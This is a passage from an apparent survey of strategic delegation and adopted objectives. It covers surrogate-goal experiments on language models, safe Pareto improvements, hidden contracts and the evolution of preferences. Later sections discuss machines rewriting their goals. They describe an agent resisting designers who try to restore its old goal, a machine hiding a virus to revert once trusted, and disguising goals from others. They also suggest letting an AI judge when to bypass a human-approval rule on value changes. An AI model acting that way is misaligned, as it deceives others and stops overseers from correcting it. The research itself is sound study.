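Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether language models could learn to treat the two kinds of threat alike. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios like David's, then filtered and corrected them by hand. Each scenario had an ordinary threat, a threat to burn money and a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on pineapple pizzas. The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often a model gave in.

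The models' normal behaviour made the test difficult. Some seemed inclined never to give in, which would make a surrogate goal trivial to add, since the agent could ignore every threat. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones. The researchers wrote longer instructions to produce more varied and sensible responses, then compared four ways of adding the surrogate goal:

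- **Prompting.** A single prompt told the model to act on the surrogate goal.
- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on answers that treated threats to burn money like ordinary threats. They used 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.
- **Three steps.** One call to the model detected a threat to burn money, a second translated it into an ordinary threat, and a third answered the translated version without any mention of a surrogate goal.
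- **Three steps with a trained translator.** This was the same procedure, with a model fine-tuned for the translation step.

The main measure compared how often a model gave in to burning threats after the change with how often it had given in to ordinary threats before. Fine-tuning gave the closest match, the three-step method was nearly as close, and prompting was much worse. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged.

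A surrogate goal could still distract an agent when nobody is threatening it. It might, for example, waste its owner's resources campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. Across 1,216 scenarios in which a model could prevent money from burning outside a threat, the methods changed its behaviour by roughly these amounts:

| Method | Change in probability of acting |
|---|---|
| Three steps | At most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
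| Prompting, with written reasoning | A little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Prompting, without written reasoning | More than 10 points |

Prompting also lowered some models' scores on general tests. Claude 3 Opus did much worse, apparently because it refused more questions, while GPT-4 was unaffected. With the three-step method, GPT-3.5 refused so many translations that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers.

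These models are several generations old, and the experiment tested only the target's behaviour. No threatener chose between rumours and burning money, so the experiment does not show whether real opponents would switch. The agents could also only give in or not. A real restaurant might answer rumours with an advertising campaign, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

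### The same game with a harmless clash

A surrogate goal changes only the objective of the target's delegate. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, develop a more general theory that also covers both sides changing their delegates' objectives. In their main example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert, and whether to send an army or only the country's leader. A country with an army can invade one without, so sending an army is better whatever the other side does. If the commissions' objectives are unchanged, both send armies, and war follows when both demand the desert.

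The parliaments could instead agree to send only their leaders. The table gives the countries' true payoffs, with Aliceland's first.

| What the commissions choose | Both send armies | Both send leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each parliament also tells its commission to value a clash between leaders at −3, as if it were a war. The commissions' adopted objectives then match the payoffs in the column with armies, so they face the same game as before. If they would have gone to war in the original game, the result is now a harmless clash between leaders.

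The false value of −3 preserves each country's leverage. If the commissions valued a clash at its true payoff of 1, both would always demand the desert, because demanding would be better whatever the other did. Each country would get 1, and a parliament that had expected to win 2 would refuse the arrangement.

To define such an improvement, let Π(Γ) be the outcome that the delegates reach when they play a game Γ. A new game Γˢ is a *safe Pareto improvement* on Γ if, for every principal i,

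ûᵢ(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ ûᵢ(Π(Γ)) with certainty.

The result with leaders is at least as good for both countries in every row, so we don't need to predict what the commissions would have done. With leaders, each country's average payoff would rise from 0.75 to 1 if each commission would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, and from −1.56 to 1 if each would have demanded it 80 per cent of the time.

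By contrast, whether a country gains from tossing a coin for the desert depends on what it would have got otherwise. If each country expects the other to back down, neither will accept the coin toss. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds that each side might claim to expect its favourite outcome even if it doesn't, because the claim supports a tougher stance.

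The guarantee needs two assumptions about the delegates. They must ignore any option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and they must play two games the same way if they differ only in their labels and in the units or starting points of their payoffs. People don't always meet the second condition. Schelling observed that labels can lead people to one of several equilibria, and a commission might behave differently when the word "army" is removed. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that matters should carry over to the new game along with the strategies.

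Neither parliament would want to disarm alone, so each instruction applies only if the other side gives a matching one. Otherwise, the commission sends an army and demands the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such instructions can form a program equilibrium, as can programs that check whether the other player submitted a copy of them, provided each player would have received at least its threat-point payoff in the original game.

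Sometimes one principal can make the improvement alone. In another of their examples, two robots share a resource and must each choose one of two projects. Robot 1 normally steals from the resource, so robot 2 guards it, which slows both down. Robot 1's owner forbids theft but tells the robot to value each combination of projects as if theft and guarding still occurred. Robot 2 no longer needs to guard the resource, the disagreement about projects stays the same, and each owner's payoff rises by at least 1 whichever projects the robots choose.

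Safe Pareto improvements don't always require false objectives. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's players privately write down a move, reveal their notes together and follow a binding agreement about what each pair of notes means. In a version of chicken, player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. With payments between the players, the agreement can produce these true payoffs:

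| What the notes say | Original game | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For example, if only player 1 dares, player 2 concedes and player 1 pays player 2 an amount of 3. If both dare, a lottery decides the outcome: they crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise. The agreement turns every payoff v into 2.5 + v/2. This halves the differences between payoffs, so the players' incentives stay in the same proportions.

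### Renegotiating after a clash

Two sides can also bargain as usual but agree that if talks fail, they will honour the result of a *simulated conflict* instead of fighting a real war. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of a lottery for a disputed territory, in which each side's chance of winning equals its chance of winning the war.

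Suppose the territory is worth 100, country A would win a war 70 per cent of the time, and each side would lose 30 by fighting. War gives A an average of 40 and B an average of 0, while the lottery, with the same odds, gives them 70 and 30. A would accept any share above 40 to avoid war, but has no reason to accept less than 70 to avoid the lottery. The two sides must therefore keep bargaining as if failure meant war, or replacing war with the lottery will make them less willing to settle.

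DiGiovanni and colleagues build this commitment into *renegotiation programs*, which can read each other's code:

1. Each program contains a default program, which bargains as its owner originally intended.
2. If both programs are able to renegotiate, they work out what their defaults would do against each other.
3. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out.
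4. Otherwise, they follow their defaults.

For example, two AI assistants might be arranging a meeting between their owners, players 1 and 2. The first slot is worth 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, the second is worth 1 to player 1 and 3 to player 2, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its owner's favourite slot, there is no meeting and both owners get nothing. Renegotiation programs could make the same demands but fall back on the third slot when those demands conflict, so each owner would get 1.

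A party that is willing to renegotiate gains if the programs agree on an improvement and loses nothing if they don't, as long as nobody punishes it for being willing. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, adding renegotiation to a program never lowers the owner's expected payoff.

The parties might still propose different improvements, which would recreate the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program offer a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program's set. Under further assumptions about beliefs, they prove that each party is willing to include enough outcomes to guarantee every party at least its worst payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the scheduling example, that payoff is 1 for each party.

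The guarantee goes no further because it gives an opponent no more than the opponent would get by conceding completely. If player 1 offered player 2 more than that after a clash, player 2 would have a reason to hold out.

### Why might the other side refuse?

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a 2026 plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists reasons why parties might reject a change that would benefit them all. One is that, just as insurance can make people careless, a party that expects conflict to be harmless may demand more from the start, so its opponent may prefer to keep conflict dangerous.

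The proposed answer is for each party to make the same demands as if the other had not taken part. A stricter version requires each party to make the same demands as if it had known in advance that the other would not take part. Suppose a party demands 60 per cent whether or not its opponent takes part, but would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known the opponent would not. That party passes the first test but fails the second. Researchers have not settled which test an opponent would insist on.

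An opponent might also stay out and bargain harder against anyone willing to take part. DiGiovanni replies that a party can offer its fallback only to opponents who don't do this, so an opponent who did would lose the benefit it was after. But an opponent might check only whether a party uses safe Pareto improvements at all, because it fears that studying the details would leave it open to exploitation. The agenda also acknowledges that the published algorithm for sets of outcomes offers the fallback unconditionally, which gives an opponent little to lose by being more aggressive. Making the offer conditional appears to solve this, but the formal argument is unfinished.

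Even if every party prefers the new arrangement to the original one, a party might prefer a third option to both. In the desert example, Aliceland could publicly order its commission to send an army and demand the desert whatever happens. If Bobbesia could still respond, it would back down, and Aliceland would get a payoff of 2. Oesterheld calls this a gap in the justification for safe Pareto improvements, since they improve on honest delegation but not necessarily on giving the delegate a hawkish objective. Renegotiation programs partly close the gap because they can take any strategy as their default, including a hawkish one.

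Credibility is also a problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues' results require each party to verify what the other's program would have done in different circumstances. A surrogate goal might require less verification. It may be enough to confirm that the delegate really has the goal and full authority to act on it, though the agenda treats this as an open question. Baumann argues that a threatener who thinks the goal is a ruse will threaten the original goal, and the agent will respond as it would have without the surrogate. The target can also compensate threateners for their doubts by conceding to a surrogate threat as readily as to the original one, even though the surrogate threat is noticeably easier to carry out. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) instead uses commitments that others can verify afterwards.

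The order of commitments matters because whoever sets the demands should still have something to lose. If an agent adopts a surrogate goal first, it will care about threats to that goal when it decides how much to demand. If its principal sets the demands first, knowing that any damage will fall on the surrogate goal, the principal has less reason to limit them. Parties that rush to commit to demands could therefore rule out surrogate goals before anyone has considered them.

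Safety rules could also accidentally prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni gives the example of developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans, but the developers would have to trust the AI to judge when the exception applied.

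## What if the new objective is hidden, faked or reversed?

A surrogate goal deflects a threat only if the threatener believes the delegate has it, and every other adopted objective described so far depends on a similar belief. But companies keep pay contracts confidential, selfish people can pretend to have a conscience, and someone who makes a commitment may want to drop it once it has worked.

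### Why secrecy removes the gain

In the quantity game, firm 1's owner raised its profit from 400 to 448 by openly getting its manager to treat a unit cost of 40 as 28, because firm 2 cut its output from 20 to 16. If the owner does the same in secret, firm 2 keeps producing 20. Firm 1's manager then produces 26, the price falls to 54 and firm 1 earns only 364. Firm 1's best response to firm 2's output of 20 was already to produce 20, so if firm 2 doesn't react, firm 1 earns less at any other output.

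Firm 2 might suspect that firm 1 has an aggressive manager and produce 16 without seeing the contract. But firm 1's owner could then earn 484 instead of 448 by secretly switching back to a manager who maximises profit. Firm 2 can work this out, so it has no reason to limit its output to 16. Only when both firms produce 20 can neither owner gain by secretly changing the manager's contract.

Secrecy can also protect both owners when their firms compete on quantity, because it spares them a prisoner's dilemma. They would therefore be glad to keep their managers' contracts confidential. Firms that compete on price would rather publish the contracts, because secrecy takes away the gain from having managers who compete less aggressively.

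Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, showed that hidden contracts do not change a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent and that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expected that these conditions would usually fail. When they do, terms that an owner includes only to motivate an employee or share risk can commit the firm as a side effect.

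A firm might, for example, pay its sales staff commission because it cannot watch them work. A rival who knows the trade can guess this without seeing a contract. The owner also can't quietly abolish commission, because the staff would stop making an effort.

### A small chance of being seen

Many contracts are neither public nor perfectly secret. Suppose that firm 2 learns the terms of firm 1's contract with probability p before choosing its output, that firm 1's manager doesn't know whether it has, and that only firm 1's owner can distort incentives. Starting from 20 units each, the owner uses the contract to raise firm 1's output by δ. If firm 2 has not seen the contract, firm 1 loses δ². If firm 2 has seen it, firm 2 produces δ/2 less and firm 1 gains 10δ − δ²/2. The average gain is

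10pδ − (1 − p/2)δ².

For any positive chance p of being seen, the first term is larger than the second when δ is small enough, because δ² shrinks faster than δ. Some distortion therefore raises firm 1's expected profit. If p is 10 per cent, for example, an extra half unit lowers firm 1's profit by 0.25 if unseen and raises it by about 4.9 if seen, an average gain of 0.26.

Firm 2 will come to expect this, even when it sees nothing. Let q₂* be its output in that case. Firm 1's owner then wants the output q₁ that maximises

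q₁ × [60 − q₁ − p(30 − q₁/2) − (1 − p)q₂*].

In equilibrium, firm 2's guess about an unseen contract is correct, so q₂* = 30 − q₁/2. Solving the two conditions together gives q₁ = 60/(3 − p). The owner gets this output by having the manager treat the unit cost as 40 − 30p/(3 − p).

| Chance that firm 2 sees the contract | Unit cost as firm 1's manager treats it | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Firm 1's profit |
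|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| 10% | 39.0 | 20.7 | 19.7 | 407 |
| 50% | 34 | 24 | 18 | 432 |
| 100% | 25 | 30 | 15 | 450 |

If firm 2 has a 50 per cent chance of seeing the contract, firm 1 gets almost two thirds of the gain it would get from a fully public one. Firm 2 holds back even when it hasn't seen the contract, because it knows that firm 1's owner had a reason to make the manager aggressive.

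This argument applies only to games in which small distortions produce small reactions. In the earlier game between Row and Column, Row either switches to Down or stays with Up. Column gets 1 if it makes no commitment. With its best commitment, it gets about 5.7 if Row sees the commitment and about 0.7 if Row doesn't. Column therefore gains from committing only if the chance that Row sees the commitment is above about 6 per cent.

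The argument also depends on firm 2 seeing the contract accurately whenever it sees it. Suppose instead that firm 2 always hears a rumour about the contract, that any rumour could be wrong, and that firm 2 is already certain which contract the owner would sign. Firm 2 will then attribute a surprising rumour to error, so changing the contract no longer affects its output, and the owner does no better than under complete secrecy.

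### What hidden contracts can still do

Hidden contracts can have more effect when players move in turn and the other side can at least see that it is facing a delegate. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives an example in which player 1 offers player 2 either $1 or $5 out of $6. If player 2 refuses, neither gets anything. Player 2 would accept $1, so player 1 offers that.

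Now suppose player 2 hires a delegate for a total of 50 cents. A tough contract pays the delegate for refusing a low offer or accepting a high one, while a weak contract pays him for accepting either. Player 1 can't see which contract the delegate has. A high offer leaves player 1 with $1 for certain, and a low offer leaves him with $5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough. Player 1 should make the high offer if he thinks the contract is more than 80 per cent likely to be tough.

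He has good reason to think so, because hiring a weak delegate would leave player 2 with 50 cents, less than the $1 she could get by playing the game herself. Player 1 could instead treat the hiring as a mistake and keep making low offers, which is also an equilibrium. Koçkesen and Ok find this less plausible, because hiring somebody takes time and thought.

The tough contract also withstands the objection that defeated the secret contract in the quantity game. When it works, player 1 makes the high offer and the delegate accepts it. Nobody has to carry out the threat, so player 2 gains nothing by secretly switching to a weak contract. In the quantity game, however, an aggressive manager overproduces, and the owner could save money by secretly restraining the manager.

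Koçkesen and Ok prove a general version for games in which only one side can delegate and delegating costs little. The principal will delegate if the original game has a Nash equilibrium that the principal prefers to the outcome it would otherwise get, and in which the other side always responds sensibly. This holds as long as the other side draws the kind of inference that player 1 drew. The quantity game has only one Nash equilibrium, so the principal can't use a hidden contract to reach a better one.

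All this assumes that the contract stays in force. If player 1 makes a low offer anyway, player 2 and her delegate would both like to cancel the tough contract, accept the dollar and share it. If player 1 expects this, he can ignore the delegate. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009) explain in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* that frictionless renegotiation eliminates the strategic effect of such contracts.

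They also describe a kind of friction that can preserve it. In their example, the responder gains 1 from accepting a low offer and 3 from accepting a high one. She agrees to pay a third party a fee, here set at 1, if she accepts an offer, and nothing if she refuses. Accepting a low offer would then leave her with nothing, so she may as well refuse.

At that point, she and the third party would both gain by cutting the fee to 0.5 so that she could accept. But the third party cannot see the offer. If the offer was high, she would accept it anyway and owe the full fee, so a third party who believes it was high rejects any reduction. The proposer can foresee this and makes the high offer, which leaves the responder with 2 after the fee instead of 1. The commitment holds only because the third party is uninformed. In another of Gerratana and Koçkesen's examples, a version of a game in which two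 people want to coordinate but disagree about where, the commitment fails even when the third party is uninformed.

Private information can have a similar effect. Gerratana and Koçkesen summarise a 1988 model by Mathias Dewatripont in which an established firm signs a contract with a labour union before a competitor decides whether to enter the market. By the time the union can propose new terms, the firm has learned something that the union doesn't know. In some cases, this hampers renegotiation enough for the original contract to deter entry.

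Having several delegates can also help. In *Credible Delegation*, Corts and Neher (2003) consider a company that delegates decisions to other firms, as a manufacturer might do with its dealers. They find that hidden or renegotiable contracts commit the company if and only if it delegates to several separately owned firms. Each dealer knows that the manufacturer could later change another dealer's terms, which limits the contracts the dealer will sign. Outsiders can count on those limits without seeing the contracts. Delegation can lead to tougher or gentler behaviour, depending on how the dealers compete with one another, so the method can work with strategic substitutes or complements.

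A responder can gain from the proposer's uncertainty about a delegate's objective. Suppose a project is worth $100 to the proposer and costs the responder $40 to carry out. With no uncertainty, the proposer offers $40 and keeps the whole gain. Now suppose the responder sends a delegate who is equally likely to insist on at least $59 or to settle for $21, and the proposer doesn't know which. An offer of $59 always succeeds and leaves the proposer with $41. An offer of $21 succeeds half the time, so it earns the proposer $39.50 on average. The proposer therefore offers $59, and the responder makes $19, even though the delegate's minimum averages $40, the same as the responder's cost.

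In *Opacity in Bargaining over Public Good Provision*, Lamprecht and Thum (2022) study negotiations over something that benefits both sides, such as climate protection. They suggest sending a politician with no track record, whose views the other side cannot predict. In their model the two sides always reach agreement, but they provide less of the shared good than would be best for them jointly. For the tactic to work, the side making the proposal must know that the delegate's views are hard to predict.

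### Can selfish people fake a conscience?

*If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) begins with the example of blushing. A blush can expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but in dealings that require trust, people benefit if others know that they blush. In Frank's model, people's tastes take whatever form best helps them commit to actions that they will later find unattractive. The resulting tastes differ greatly from those in standard economic models.

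*The Evolution of Morality and the Role of Commitment* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) illustrates the idea with a trust game. A trustor can keep €3 or hand it to a trustee. If handed over, the money doubles, and the trustee decides how much of the €6 to send back. A selfish trustee would keep it all, so a trustor who expects this hands over nothing, and the trustee gets nothing. If a conscience would make the trustee send back €4, and the trustor can tell, the trustor hands over the money and ends up with €4, leaving the trustee with €2.

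However, a selfish trustee who looks honest gets €6. Suppose that all honest trustees look honest, and some fakers do too. The trustor gains from handing over the money only if more than three quarters of those who look honest are honest, because a three-quarters chance of €4 is worth only the €3 the trustor would have had anyway. For honesty to earn more than faking, trustors must also detect more than two thirds of fakers, because a faker who escapes one time in three averages €2, the same as an honest trustee. If checking takes effort, trustors will check less when fakers are rare, which may allow fakers to persist in an evolving population.

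Akdeniz and van Veelen agree that a newcomer who only seemed committed could have an advantage. They suggest setting that puzzle aside and looking at how people behave. In experiments, people turn down unfair offers even when this loses them money, and they send back money they were trusted with. Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that evolution has found some way to make us committed. The experiments are good evidence that people have these preferences, but weaker evidence that strangers can recognise them.

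The preferences a person would want to fake also depend on whether others can choose their partners. A trustee who looks honest attracts trustors. In an ultimatum game, a responder who looks ready to reject low offers will get better offers from a proposer who has no alternative, but a proposer who can choose will look for someone more accommodating.

Others may be able to learn a machine's goals by inspecting its code. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical community of machines that submit their code to a program which reports only their goals. A machine's actions would also reveal some of its goals, and to disguise those goals it would sometimes have to act against its own interests.

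A machine would do best if it could convince others that it had changed its goals without doing so. Other machines would know this and look for evidence that was hard to fake. Miller and colleagues therefore expect many kinds of machine to favour goals that are easy to verify.

A machine that can prove its honesty may have to do so. Miller and colleagues compare this to a spell that visibly forces people to tell the truth, which they could cast on themselves before a first date or a criminal trial. If such a spell existed, anyone who declined to use it would look dishonest.

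But honesty can also be a disadvantage. In another of their examples, a machine defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone and destroys a weak one, but if it can't tell which kind it is facing, it only raids the surrounding fields. An honest machine announces that the castle is strong whenever that is true, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak. Everyone knows that a dishonest machine would claim strength in either case, so the attacker learns nothing from its claims. If destruction of the castle is a loss of 10 and a raid is a loss of 2, the honest machine loses 5 on average and the dishonest one loses 2.

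### Would a machine change its goals and keep the change?

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the well-known argument that almost all advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his presentation of the paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books and then acquires the goal of burning them. It would now work against everything it had wanted before, so while it still loves books, it has a strong reason to prevent the change.

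Omohundro allows three exceptions. A machine might have a goal that refers to its own stored goals, such as wanting the number in a certain part of its memory to be zero. It might delete part of a complicated goal to save storage space. And it might add a desire for retribution, even if carrying it out would leave the machine worse off, and reveal this desire to an opponent to deter an attack. He credits the last exception to the researcher Carl Shulman.

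Miller and colleagues think the third exception covers a vast number of situations. They argue that a machine will usually change its goals only if it expects to do better by its *old* goals, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its goals. A machine far more powerful than everyone else would have little reason to change its goals.

Miller and colleagues argue that changing an agent's goals may itself be part of the behaviour that best serves the old ones. This is their reply to the objection that the first condition can look contradictory, since the agent could adopt the better behaviour and keep its goals. In their example, a villain with a gun and a brain scanner will shoot unless the scanner shows that the victim's values have changed, so no action that leaves those values in place will satisfy him.

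A machine might want to promise Alice a reward for helping it. She doesn't believe the promise, because once she has helped, the machine would be better off keeping the reward. If the machine visibly gives itself a strong dislike of breaking its word, she can believe it. It could also make itself hate settling for a small share, and so bargain like the tough delegates described earlier, with the same risk of deadlock. A machine that wants paperclips could even make itself hate green ones, so that future enemies would spite it by making green paperclips, which count as much as any others toward its original goal.

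A machine might achieve some of this without changing its goals, by keeping its promises to protect its reputation. But Miller and colleagues note that reputation is less reassuring when a machine can rewrite its goals. After breaking its word, the machine could modify itself to regain people's trust, so it would have less to lose by cheating.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, show that Omohundro's argument also depends on how a machine evaluates its future. At each step in their model, an agent chooses an action and the goal that it will have at the next step. They compare three kinds of agent:

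| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects its later actions to follow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Its present plan | Adopts a goal that everything satisfies |
| Ignorant | Its current goal | Its present plan | Is indifferent to changes, so may damage itself |
| Realistic | Its current goal | The goal it will have then | Makes only harmless changes |

One of their examples is a chess program that can submit a command in place of a move and set its own utility to 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic program submits the command because its future self will be perfectly satisfied. A realistic program doesn't, because it predicts that its future self would no longer try to win, which is a bad result by its current goal. An ignorant program doesn't account for how the command would change its play, so it has no preference either way.

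Everitt and colleagues prove that realistic agents preserve their goals, but they assume that an agent's changes to itself cannot affect what it observes, so nobody in the model can react to a new goal. This works like a secret contract in the quantity game and leads to the same conclusion.

Without that assumption, a realistic agent would sometimes change its goal. Suppose a program that aims to maximise profit runs firm 1. If firm 2 can't see the program's goal, the program expects to earn 400 by keeping it and less by changing it. If firm 2 can see the goal and respond to it, the program does better by rewriting itself to treat the unit cost as 25, which earns it 450. In both cases, the program judges the change by its current goal. Omohundro therefore disagrees with Miller and colleagues less about how a rational machine decides than about how often other agents will be able to see its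 goals and respond to them.

The argument for goal preservation also helps explain why a change might last. After the rewrite, the program judges its options by the new goal, and by that goal a return to maximising profit would be a mistake. An owner who hires a manager still wants ordinary profit and may renegotiate, but when an agent changes its own goal, there may be nobody left who holds the old one. The program's designers might want to restore the old goal, but Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent would resist them too.

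The earlier self could still arrange a reversal in advance. Miller and colleagues imagine a machine that hides a virus near its code to restore its old goals once other agents trust it. Its later self would not want this and would spend resources searching for the virus. Potential partners would also worry about the virus. Both the search and the partners' doubts reduce the benefit of changing goals.

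Another danger is that one change of goals can lead to another. In Miller and colleagues' example, a machine that wants paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks form an alliance, and each adopts the goal of making both. They then meet a stronger machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Suppose a war would leave the allies with 20 paperclips and 20 thumbtacks, while giving in would lead to 100 thumbtacks and no paperclips. If they give each product a weight of one half, giving in is worth 50 to them and fighting is worth 20. The first machine therefore gives in, which is a disaster by its original goal because it results in no paperclips instead of 20.

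It could have prevented this by adopting a new goal that also required it to refuse any later change that would be worse by the standard of its original goal. But the same precaution could worry its allies, because an agent that values thumbtacks has less reason to trust a partner whose preference for thumbtacks still depends on an older preference for paperclips.

### Is it rational to act on a disposition chosen for its effects?

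Philosophers have debated a version of this question for people whose desires stay the same. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, a billionaire will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to keep the money, so by the afternoon you will have no reason to. If you know this at midnight, it is hard to see how you can sincerely intend to drink it.

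David Gauthier argued that rationality does not require people to judge each act separately. Darwall (2022) summarises Gauthier's theory of *constrained maximisation*, under which people should keep mutually beneficial agreements in a prisoner's dilemma and otherwise maximise their own utility. The reason is that people who accept this rule can make agreements that others cannot. *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (MacIntosh, 2022) describes Gauthier's original view that if forming an intention was the best thing to do, then acting on it is rational too, even when the act itself makes things worse.

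A leader who wants to minimise harm might best prevent a nuclear attack by sincerely intending to retaliate. If the attack came anyway, Gauthier's first theory would make it rational to retaliate, although this would only add to the harm. He revised the theory in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). Under the new test, people should carry out an intention only if they still expect to end up better off than if they had never formed it. It is still rational to drink the toxin, since $1 million and a day's illness are better than neither, but not to retaliate, since the leader can no longer expect to end up better off once the attack has come.

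The new test also rules out some useful promises. MacIntosh describes a prisoner's dilemma in which the other player moves first and is 80 per cent likely to cooperate if you are certain to cooperate afterwards. You get 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and nothing for cooperating with a defector, so the commitment is worth 2.4 on average, compared with 1 without it. But one time in five you would have to cooperate with someone who had already defected, which would leave you worse off than if you had made no commitment. MacIntosh reports that Gauthier accepted that his theory forbids this commitment.

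Derek Parfit held that it can be rational to acquire a disposition even if it is not rational to act on it. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) was his second attempt to refute Gauthier's argument. An online essay, *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, makes a similar point with the example of someone who is rewarded for honestly believing the conclusion of a fallacious argument. The argument is still fallacious, even though the reward may be worth having.

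MacIntosh raises a more practical problem for both of Gauthier's theories. Once your disposition to cooperate has persuaded the other player to cooperate, you no longer need it, and by the same standard you used to adopt it, you should switch to a disposition to defect. The other player can foresee this and won't cooperate. MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem. It arises because your desires haven't changed and still determine which disposition is best.

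MacIntosh concludes that you must change the desires themselves. A prisoner would have to start caring more about keeping a promise than about getting a shorter sentence, and would then want to cooperate. Many philosophers would call it bad faith to adopt new aims for such a reason, but MacIntosh argues that this view leads to contradictions. He proposes judging the decision to change by the old aims and the later acts by the new ones.

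In the nuclear case, the leader would have to come to want revenge. Suppose an attack does 100 units of harm, retaliation adds another 100, and the change cuts the chance of an attack from 50 to 5 per cent. The expected harm falls from 50 to 10 units, so the change is well worth making by the leader's original aim of minimising harm. But if an attack still comes, the leader will choose to retaliate and double the harm.

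## Which preferences last in a population that keeps changing?

A leader who comes to want revenge changes preferences once. In a population, newcomers with other preferences keep arriving, and the preferences that succeed become more common. A preference that helps the first person who adopts it may therefore die out later, or create the conditions for quite different preferences to spread.

Economists study which preferences last using *indirect evolution*, an approach that Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered in 1992. Preferences guide how people act, and the resulting true payoffs determine which preferences spread, whether by inheritance or because people imitate whoever is doing well. In Güth and Yaari's simple example game, a taste for reciprocity survives because players know each other's preferences.

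To define evolutionary stability exactly, let V(a, b) be the average true payoff of someone with preference a who meets someone with preference b. Preference a is evolutionarily stable if, for every other preference b, one of these conditions holds:

- V(a, a) > V(b, a), so a rare newcomer does worse than the established population; or
- V(a, a) = V(b, a) and V(a, b) > V(b, b), so a newcomer keeps up against the established population but does worse when it meets its own kind.

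If newcomers can do equally well in both kinds of meeting but never better, the preference is *neutrally stable*. Selection neither favours nor removes the newcomers.

### What others can see

If people can't see each other's preferences, a distorted objective has the same problem as a secret contract, because it changes only its owner's behaviour. In 2001, Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo showed that evolution then favours people who pursue their true payoffs, provided the population is large and people meet at random.

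Population size matters because selection favors those who do better than others. If the two firms in the quantity game are the entire population, and one becomes spiteful and produces 30 while the other produces 20, the spiteful firm's profit falls from 400 to 300, but its rival's falls to 200. The spiteful firm now earns more than its rival, so its preference spreads. In a large population, hurting one rival barely changes the average profit.

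Visible preferences can also spread when they are very rare. In the quantity game, if people differ only in how much they care about each other, the population settles on mild spite, with each firm producing 22.5 and earning 337.5. If a few newcomers are visibly indifferent to every outcome, any output is a best response for them. They can therefore produce 22.5 against the established firms, earning 337.5 like everyone else, and 15 with each other, earning 450. If they make up 1 per cent of the population, they average 338.6, and their advantage grows as they become more common.

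The economist Arthur Robson described this kind of invasion in 1990, and it became known as the *secret handshake*. Newcomers behave like everyone else until they recognise one another, so they risk nothing while they are rare.

In 2007, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya used the idea to study which outcomes can last in two-player games with finitely many moves when *every* possible preference over the outcomes may appear. In their results, an outcome is efficient if the players could not both do better by switching to another shared way of playing, and an equilibrium is strict if each player would do worse by changing its move.

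| Chance of seeing the other player's preferences | What can last |
|---|---|
| None | Only Nash equilibria of the true payoffs, including every strict one |
| Certain | Only efficient outcomes |
| Almost none | No outcome without randomising that isn't a Nash equilibrium, and some inefficient strict equilibria fail too |
| Almost certain | No inefficient outcome without randomising |

Game B, the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, shows why even a small chance of being seen can be disruptive. Suppose everyone is selfish and defects, and each player has an independent 10 per cent chance of seeing the other's preferences. Indifferent newcomers cooperate only when they see that the other player is also indifferent. When two of them meet, both cooperate 1 per cent of the time, only one does 18 per cent of the time, and neither does 81 per cent of the time. They average 1.29 with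 each other and still get 1 from selfish players, so they spread.

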